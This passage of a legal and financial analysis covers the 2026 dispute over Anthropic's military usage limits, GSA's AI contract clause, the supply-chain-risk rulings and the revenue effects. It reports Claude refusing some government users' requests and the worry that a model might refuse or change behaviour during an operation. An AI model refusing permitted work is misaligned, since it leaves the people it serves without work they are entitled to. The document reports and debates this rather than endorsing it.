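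The draft would have overridden any written limit on lawful use. Its "eyes off" rules would also have made monitoring harder by letting staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident, with a log that the government could read. Checking whether an agency was breaking a usage policy would probably not have qualified. But GSA stated that the ban on refusals didn't require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Vendors that wanted to keep a limit would therefore have had a reason to move it from their policy into the model's training, where it is hardest to tell a legitimate use from a forbidden one.

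An agency could still have accepted a vendor's limits, because the draft allowed the two sides to revise the section on licences and refusals in an individual order. A lab would have had to win that concession from each agency, or persuade its resellers to do so.

After heavy criticism from the industry, GSA published a new version on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that GSA had removed the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the work defined in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to do it. The revision also removed the option of negotiating changes order by order, so any adjustment needed a contracting officer's written authorisation.

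GSA issued a final version on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) finds it narrower than the June draft in several respects, while FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes a few terms that became tougher. The list below gives the main changes apart from the licence.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
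|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | Any AI capability provided or used under the contract | A language model processes government data, with some exceptions | A language model is a material part of what the government is buying and handles its data directly |
| Accuracy and neutrality | Commercial efforts to ensure both | Supplier must ensure both | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
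| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Conflict with the supplier's own terms | Clause wins | Clause wins | Clause wins |

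The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it applies to new GSA solicitations and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The article's summary of the clause omits the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. GSA issued the text as a class deviation, which departs from the agency's own purchasing regulation and acts as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause to its main contract catalogue in a November update, according to the law firm alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

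Within about three months, GSA dropped the term that would have overridden vendors' usage policies most directly. The clause can still override a usage policy that conflicts with it, and an agency can still define the work to include something a vendor forbids. The two sides then have to settle the matter in that contract. Resellers are in a more awkward position because, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), they may be responsible for meeting the clause even if they don't control the model. They may come to prefer developers with fewer restrictions.

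GSA's retreat doesn't bind the Pentagon in its separate agreements with AI developers. The department's objection to vendors' limits also extends beyond licence terms.

### The military's case for control

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* explains the military's worry more fully than the officials' complaints about Anthropic do. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of decisions that AI supports. That includes control over which model handles a task, when the version changes, what the system refuses, who can read the logs and who approves the final action.

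Under this definition, having a human approve every action isn't enough. A planning staff might use a model to draw up options for a commander. If the vendor updates its safety software overnight and the model stops suggesting a lawful type of strike, the commander still makes the decision, but from a shorter list, and nobody on the staff may know that the list has changed. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* adds a slower version of the problem, in which staff get used to what a model will do and stop asking for anything else. The military may also be unable to find out why a model refused, since only the vendor knows how its filters work. On a classified network, the vendor may know little about how the military is using the model.

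Its proposed remedy is to make models replaceable. The military would own a layer of software that sends tasks to interchangeable models, applies its own rules to their answers, keeps the logs and can return to an earlier version. Before buying, the military would ask whether a mission could continue if the supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

This is a conceptual argument by two academics and doesn't document a case in which an update narrowed a commander's choices. The concern is still reasonable, because a government answers legally and politically for what its forces do and the vendor mostly doesn't. But the argument conflates published limits with unexpected updates, which have different solutions. A commander who knows in advance that a model won't select targets on its own can plan around that, much as he plans around the range of an aircraft. An unannounced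 change does more damage, and the military can protect itself with a notice period and a right to keep using the old version. GSA's March draft similarly required suppliers to make reasonable efforts to provide 30 days of overlapping access before replacing a major version.

A vendor could accept an "all lawful uses" term and still release an update that handled some military task badly. The Pentagon did not insist on full technical control in its deal with OpenAI, which says it can keep updating its safety software at its own discretion. Such updates can narrow a commander's options. The department apparently found that easier to accept than Anthropic's explicit restrictions, which suggests that it objected at least partly to a company having a written veto, and not only to the risk of losing a capability.

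If the military could replace one model with another, it would depend less on any one lab, and the lab would have less bargaining power. The lab's power would fall further if the government held the model's weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that such a government can use the model on its own terms, because no vendor can withdraw it. The government could also retrain the model to refuse less, and no outside company would be monitoring its use. The licence could still limit that use, but the lab would be unlikely to learn of a breach.

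## What the US government did when Anthropic refused its terms

When Anthropic won its Pentagon award in July 2025, its usage policy for military work already contained the two red lines. The Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and nobody in the department had recorded a supply chain concern about it. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the two lawsuits Anthropic later brought. The government disputed very little of this history.

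### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft wording with the under secretary, Emil Michael, from early December until 4 March.

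Amodei's case was partly technical. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders also said in a December meeting that the department could get an exception to a red line only by calling the company in real time. Anthropic was offering to bend its limits, but an officer would understandably dislike having to phone a supplier during an operation.

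On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in all the department's contracts for AI services. From then on, accepting Anthropic's limits would have required an exception to a department-wide rule.

US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that same month. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself submitted press reports to the court that identify this as the operation in which the military's use of Claude caused friction. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use in a conversation with a company that sells operational software to the department. The government's record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael didn't identify any step Anthropic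 took to stop the use, and he wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted it. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

So there is little evidence that the two sides disagreed about the operation. But the department had learned that a supplier might ask questions about an operation, and its lawyers later emphasized this.

### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

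Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until late afternoon on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

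Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. President Trump invoked the act in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors, which had never made them.

It isn't clear that the act could have forced Anthropic to give up its limits. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms and that it had no unrestricted Claude to sell. The government could have replied that the rules let the Commerce Department require a supplier to accept an order anyway, and that Anthropic had already loosened its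 policy for official customers. No court ruled on these arguments because the government never carried out the threat.

Judge Lin thought that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since invoking the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation meant that the company endangered national security. They don't contradict each other completely, because a department could need a product badly and, for that reason, worry that it might refuse a task at the wrong moment. But it would make no sense to compel supplies from a company suspected of planning sabotage, and the government would soon need to make nearly that accusation against Anthropic.

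On 26 February Amodei published a statement saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He added that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

### The announcements of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Department of War, got six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during that period.

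A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order on X. It directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic would have to keep serving the department for up to six months. That evening the company said it had heard nothing directly from the White House or the department about the state of the talks and would fight any designation in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026).

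Civilian agencies acted within hours. GSA took Claude off USAi, its platform for AI tools, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model.

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic was the broadest of these measures and had the weakest legal basis. Taken literally, it would have made Amazon choose between selling cloud services to the military and selling them to Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban, but they refused to agree to a court order blocking it, and the department didn't withdraw it. A contractor that ignored it would have risked losing future contracts, since the department can quietly choose other firms.

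### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received its letter the next day. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts. The department relied on two statutes, section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code. Both concern "supply chain risk" but define it differently.

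| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence act for fiscal 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
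| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or command of forces | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| What it forbids | Buying from the supplier for those systems, directly or through others | Agency contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
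| Main procedural check | Advance notice to Congress that discusses the alternatives considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay in an urgent case |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

Congress passed section 3252 because it feared that foreign intelligence services and other hostile groups could tamper with equipment on its way to the military. Section 4713 lets an agency act against a wider range of suppliers. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes that section as "rarely used".

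A designation under either law binds the government's buyers and the companies working for them. It doesn't forbid a defence contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the government, but in practice the boundary is unclear. The contract clause that implements section 4713 orders covers anything a contractor uses "as part of the performance of the contract", and an analysis in the National Law Review raises the question of whether this includes accounting or personnel software that runs on Claude. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products altogether because they can't tell which uses are covered.

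Because the department used both laws, it needed to win under only one, and Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders in federal district court in San Francisco, and the section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit.

### The California ruling

On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked all three measures before her. In her decision, reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she said the case touched on "an important public debate" about AI. The injunction didn't require the department to buy anything from Anthropic, and officials could still switch suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency order to suspend the injunction.

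Her final judgment on 27 August went against the government on nearly every claim. The entire rationale for the section 3252 designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post and was the person negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth's letters to Congress didn't discuss less intrusive measures, although the law requires them to.

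The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn declarations that it can't access a model once the department has installed it. The company can't see the department's prompts, and it can change a model only by supplying a newly trained one, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government did not rebut this and dropped the claim, arguing instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future model. Judge Lin pointed out that the department decides whether to install future models, and that many other software suppliers could also hide something harmful in their products.

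The government's remaining argument concerned trust. Michael's memo said that Anthropic's risk level rose as it insisted on its terms, and rose further as it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin held that a company doesn't become an adversary by arguing openly about a contract, and that Congress wrote section 3252 for covert acts. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She relied heavily on the wording of the two social media posts, which referred to "arrogance", "corporate virtue-signaling" and a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY".

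The government had a reasonable answer to the claim that it was punishing Anthropic for its speech. Its lawyers argued that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the department acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. They also asked why the department had kept negotiating if its real grievance was publicity. Judge Lin replied that the same limits had applied for two years without anyone in the department mentioning a supply chain risk, and that Hegseth first raised the designation after the dispute reached the newspapers.

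On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. He had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, so the email is difficult for the government to explain. Judge Lin took it as evidence that the security rationale was a pretext for retaliation. It fits at least as well with the department wanting the contract and using the designation as pressure to get it. If so, the security rationale was still a pretext, but the government was punishing Anthropic more for refusing to sell on the government's terms than for its speech.

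The government's later conduct also weakened its claim that Anthropic was a danger. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei held talks with senior White House officials about collaborating on it. According to news reports in the case record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, began using Mythos at about the same time.

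Judge Lin also found that the government had violated due process by acting before Anthropic could respond. She cited a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice before listing it as a Chinese military company. She saw no reason to give an American supplier less protection. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also repeated that the department could choose whatever AI supplier it liked, so her judgment protects a company from punishment without securing it a contract.

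### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Anthropic did worse from the start in Washington, where three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while they considered the case. Their order, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department obtains AI during a military conflict. The judges also said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the exclusion, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, welcomed the order and said the military needs full access to Claude if it builds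 the model into its sensitive systems.

The same judges upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Neomi Rao joined it.

Most of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it functions. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow written principles that the company calls a constitution. Katsas reasoned that this training deliberately changes what Claude will do, and so manipulates it in the plain sense of the word. On this reading, the supplier's motive doesn't matter. Katsas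 accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", and he considered manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, as quoted by RedState.

He then asked whether the department had reasonable grounds for concern. He pointed to times Claude had refused government users' requests, and to the dispute over the overseas operation, which he thought had left the department unsure how Claude would perform. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its models after installation, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

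The majority quickly rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It said Hegseth didn't have to review Claude's uses system by system, because he could reasonably prefer a "clean break". Given the need to act fast, telling Anthropic afterwards and letting it contest the decision satisfied due process. The majority also said the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, a refusal the First Amendment doesn't protect, rather than for its views on regulation. It noted that the department had kept pursuing a deal even after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI.

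Katsas could disagree with Judge Lin on speech without overruling her because he reviewed only the section 4713 exclusion, while she had examined a designation and the president's and Hegseth's posts. The two courts hardly disagree on the statutes. Katsas accepted that the words "adversary" and "subvert" in section 3252 suggest hostile intent, and that Judge Lin could reasonably find none in Anthropic's conduct. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress could have used that narrower wording in section 4713, the 2018 law, but chose "any person" and "manipulate" instead.

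The best practical argument for the government's position is that soldiers suffer in the same way whether a model fails them because of its supplier's malice or principles. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief for the government and makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. The institute says a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

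Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "or otherwise manipulate" alongside the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith. The National Law Review's analysis shows how far the majority's reading might go. An online software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government its service, and a developer that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product. Almost every software supplier would meet the definition, and whether the government barred one would depend only on whether the secretary judged its exclusion necessary.

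The facts also fit the majority's theory less well than its summary suggests. In the California case, the government didn't dispute that the two red lines were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used its model. The most prominent refusal in that record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. So the training that Katsas classed as manipulation wasn't what the two sides had been negotiating over. The majority would reply that a company that trains a model to hold values might also train it to hold the company's red lines, and that the department can't see inside the model to check. That is a fair worry about any model, but the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than its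 competitors.

GSA's spring draft would have pushed suppliers to move their limits from contracts into training, but under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a limit in the training makes the supplier a supply chain risk. A contractual limit is safer unless the customer decides that the supplier's refusal to drop it is a reason for distrust.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case, a procedure called rehearing en banc. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI controversies. Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that Congress required. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk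 Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company warned that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

Outside lawyers made similar points. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the petition.

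In its reply, filed on 18 November, the government told the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. This is hard to accept, given how many suppliers the majority's definition could cover, though the government can fairly say that the panel ruled on one secretary's decision about one product. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample.

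The court hadn't ruled on the petition when Morse wrote on 20 November. Until it rules, Anthropic's position depends on which law a contracting officer cites. Judge Lin's permanent injunction protects the company from the section 3252 designation and the February orders, but the section 4713 exclusion remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says contractors should treat the exclusion as "an active compliance requirement".

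### The export restrictions of June 2026

Both lawsuits were still pending when the Commerce Department imposed the export restrictions that led Anthropic to temporarily switch off two models for all customers.

Export controls and government purchasing fall under different laws. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It is meant to protect national security and foreign policy, chiefly by keeping technology with military uses away from rival states. The controls apply to the technology itself, so they bind its owner even if the owner has never sold anything to the government. They can also disrupt domestic business, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California can count as exporting it to that person's country. A company that can't check every user's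 nationality might find it safer to shut a service down than to risk a violation, which is one possible reason for Anthropic's decision.

The evidence that the restrictions were further punishment for the Pentagon dispute is mostly their timing. They came three months after the designations, and offices of the Commerce Department had removed Anthropic's products from their systems in March, after the president's order. But by June the White House had been discussing Mythos with Anthropic for two months, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to cripple the company. Commerce also backed down, while the Pentagon has defended its exclusion at every stage of the litigation.

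In her August judgment, Judge Lin looked for signs of the government's motive in its conduct before and after the designations, but she didn't cite the export restrictions. That omission is only weak evidence that the restrictions were unconnected to the dispute, because Anthropic hadn't challenged them in that lawsuit. Her earlier injunction wouldn't have prevented them, because it left the government free to take any lawful action it could have taken before 27 February. The restrictions may have had nothing to do with the dispute, in which case a lab on good terms with the Pentagon could face them too.

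### Which measures would reach a company without a contract

A lab that had never sold directly to the government would have had less to lose from the president's order of 27 February. It could still have lost some business through intermediaries. State Department staff were told to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor, and an agency can also drop another company's product because it is built on the lab's model.

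Neither supply chain law requires the company to hold a government contract. Both let an agency exclude a supplier further down the chain, and section 4713 extends to "any person". If a lab sells only to private firms and one of them puts the model into a defence product, the Pentagon could order that firm to remove it. The Pentagon's case would be weaker than the one it had against Anthropic, because Katsas relied on Claude's place in the department's systems, its refusals to government users and a dispute over contract terms. A lab that did no government work would provide few such grounds.

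A lab that had never negotiated with the department would also have a stronger First Amendment claim. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's claim because the company had turned down a term that the department considered essential. Officials who blacklisted a lab that had never negotiated with them would need a different explanation. And if the lab wanted no government work, an exclusion confined to that work would lose it little except business from contractors who, out of caution, stopped using its products elsewhere.

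Hegseth's ban on commercial activity would have hurt a lab without contracts as much as one with them, since it targeted the lab's private customers and suppliers. Judge Lin has ruled it unlawful, and the government doesn't defend it, but it stood for almost four weeks before she blocked it. In that time, law firms advised defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the government's measures.

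The Defense Production Act is partly meant for companies that don't want to sell, so it gives officials who can't buy a model another way to get one. Refusing all public work might even weaken a lab's defence against such an order. The rules let a supplier reject an order because the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, but only if the supplier doesn't discriminate among customers. A lab that serves banks and hospitals but turns away the army plainly discriminates. A lab would be better placed to resist if it offered everyone the same usage policy and lost the contract because the army wouldn't accept it.

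Export controls would apply in full to such a lab. They also cut off all of Anthropic's customers from two of its products, which the Pentagon's measures never did.

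## What refusing cost Anthropic, and how others would fare

Government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to its prospectus. The company's revenue from 2023 through 2025 totaled $5.0 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), so 1% of its revenue in any one of those years was less than $50 million.

The Pentagon took its business elsewhere, but slowly. The military kept using Claude in the conflict with Iran after the February ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over 'supply chain risk' designation*. By mid-June, Fortune (2026) reported, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". Since the contracts were so small, any serious loss had to come mostly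 from private customers who stayed away because of the dispute.

### The losses Anthropic's executives predicted

When Anthropic sued on 9 March, ten days after the president's order, three executives gave the courts sworn estimates of the damage (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, 2026). Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", an estimate adjusted for how likely each customer was to read the ban in the broadest way. He thought Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the department.

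Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million a year from existing and planned Pentagon contracts. He had forecast more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, and billions within five years. Annual recurring revenue is what customers currently pay, projected over a full year, so it can rise quickly. Anthropic's public-sector figure had quadrupled between December and January.

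Ramasamy's forecast seems inconsistent with the prospectus, since half a billion dollars is 3.6% of the $14 billion annual run rate Anthropic reported for its whole business in February. But he was predicting future sales, and he may have included those made through partners such as Palantir, while the prospectus counts contracts with agencies. Anthropic's private sales have also grown so fast that half a billion would now be less than 1% of the total. Anthropic mainly lost a government market it expected to grow into, and past revenue doesn't measure the size of that loss.

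Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, gave the most concrete evidence, describing particular customers. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model in work for the Food and Drug Administration, which eliminated more than $100 million in expected sales. The dispute disrupted talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions. A $15 million contract was on hold, and a financial technology firm had halved a $10 million one, citing the "situation" with the Pentagon. Together these come to about $300 million, most of it business that Anthropic hoped to win. That is far short of multiple billions, though Smith could only describe customers who had reacted within ten days.

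Without the FDA work, the private deals come to $200 million, or about 1.4% of the February run rate. This figure is some evidence of how much private revenue a hostile government can endanger. It is well below the 5% in the earlier example, but it covers only the first few days.

Some customers reacted more strongly than the law required. At a hearing on 24 March, government lawyers agreed that a defence contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. Yet the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes small developers who didn't know whether they could keep using the tool, or even use open-source libraries containing code that Claude had written. Trade associations feared that the department would reject existing products because Claude had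 helped to write them. Anthropic would probably have lost less if Hegseth's announcement had stayed within the law.

### How far to trust the figures

To win an injunction, Anthropic had to show harm that a later payment couldn't repair, so its executives had a reason to give high estimates. The government had strong reason to challenge their claims, but it didn't dispute that customers had reacted as Smith described. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated those reactions as established fact. But the judge described the billions in estimated harm as something Anthropic "fears" would happen if the full restrictions stood.

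A prospectus creates a different incentive, because investors can sue a company over risks it left out. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February measures, Mint reports. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that customers could delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protection. A customer might, for example, buy only with the right to cancel without penalty if the government widened its ban, so Anthropic would bear that risk.

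The word "may" is weak evidence that a company has not yet suffered material losses, since a company that had would be unwise to describe them as only a possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $100 million to settle charges that it had described the misuse of user data as a possibility when it knew the misuse had already occurred. The evidence is weak because lawyers also use the word out of habit.

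| Evidence | Where it comes from | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| $5.0 billion of revenue in 2023–2025 | Anthropic's annual accounts | Auditors |
| Revenue in each quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's interim accounts | The rules for a prospectus don't require an audit |
| Government contracts under 1% of revenue | A statement in the prospectus | No audit, but investors can sue if it is false |
| A partner dropped Claude for FDA work, and over 100 business customers asked about the ban | Smith's sworn statement | The government didn't dispute it |
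| "Multiple billions" of lost revenue in 2026 | Rao's sworn forecast | None, since the courts blocked most of the measures |
| Two-thirds of Pentagon workflows moved by June | The department's post on X | None |

### Revenue before and after the refusal

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). It was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic was already under sanction by the end of the first quarter. Its revenue grew by 145% in the first full quarter after the refusal and by 47% in the next.

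The run rate shows no slowdown after February either. According to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, it rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion around the end of May. Anthropic had said that its run rate grew more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. At exactly tenfold a year, the rise from $14 billion to $47 billion would have taken a little over six months, but it took less than four.

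Consumers seem to have rewarded Anthropic for a while. Claude went to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps on the weekend after the ban, when some ChatGPT users were calling for a boycott of OpenAI over its own deal with the Pentagon. But a chart position reflects new downloads over a short period, not how many people stayed or paid, and Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later, according to Kahawatungu. Those dates fall on either side of the dispute, so the increase doesn't show how many customers joined because of it or despite it.

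### Why the growth doesn't show that refusing was free

Even a large loss of revenue would be hard to see in numbers that change this fast. If Rao was right and Anthropic lost $2 billion in revenue over the last three quarters of 2026, it lost about $670 million a quarter. Without that loss, second-quarter revenue would have been $12.2 billion instead of $11.6 billion, and growth would have been 159% instead of 145%. Nobody could tell from the accounts whether growth of 145% had been reduced by such a loss. The lost revenue would matter much more to profit, because Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

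The growth has other good explanations. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic credits demand for Claude, wider adoption by businesses, and products such as Claude Code. The company also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers spend about nine times what they spent a year earlier. Those customers are mostly responding to the product, and would probably have increased their spending by about as much if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's terms.

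Particle News notes that demand had also strained Anthropic's supply of computing power. A company short of computing power can lose a bank as a customer and sell the same capacity to another waiting business. The loss hardly affects its revenue until computing power is no longer scarce.

The slower third quarter is also weak evidence that refusing the Pentagon hurt Anthropic. Understanding AI calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances. Mowshowitz attributes it to unpopular models, customers' problems with data retention on one of them, and stronger competition from OpenAI, and mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. He doesn't blame the Pentagon. The June export restrictions might have contributed, but the quarterly totals don't isolate their effect.

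Judge Lin also blocked the broadest measures after about four weeks, but the Pentagon's exclusion under the other supply chain law stayed in force. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked for Now* (2026), the government reported on 6 April that agencies had restored access to Anthropic's products and told contractors to reinstate its services. Rao's forecast assumed that all the measures would stand, so what happened afterwards can't disprove it. A company that refused the same demand and lost in court might do far worse.

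Rao's prediction that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and raise the cost of funding is easier to check against later events. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Investors may have sought somewhat better terms than they otherwise would have, but any such effect was small compared with their demand for the shares.

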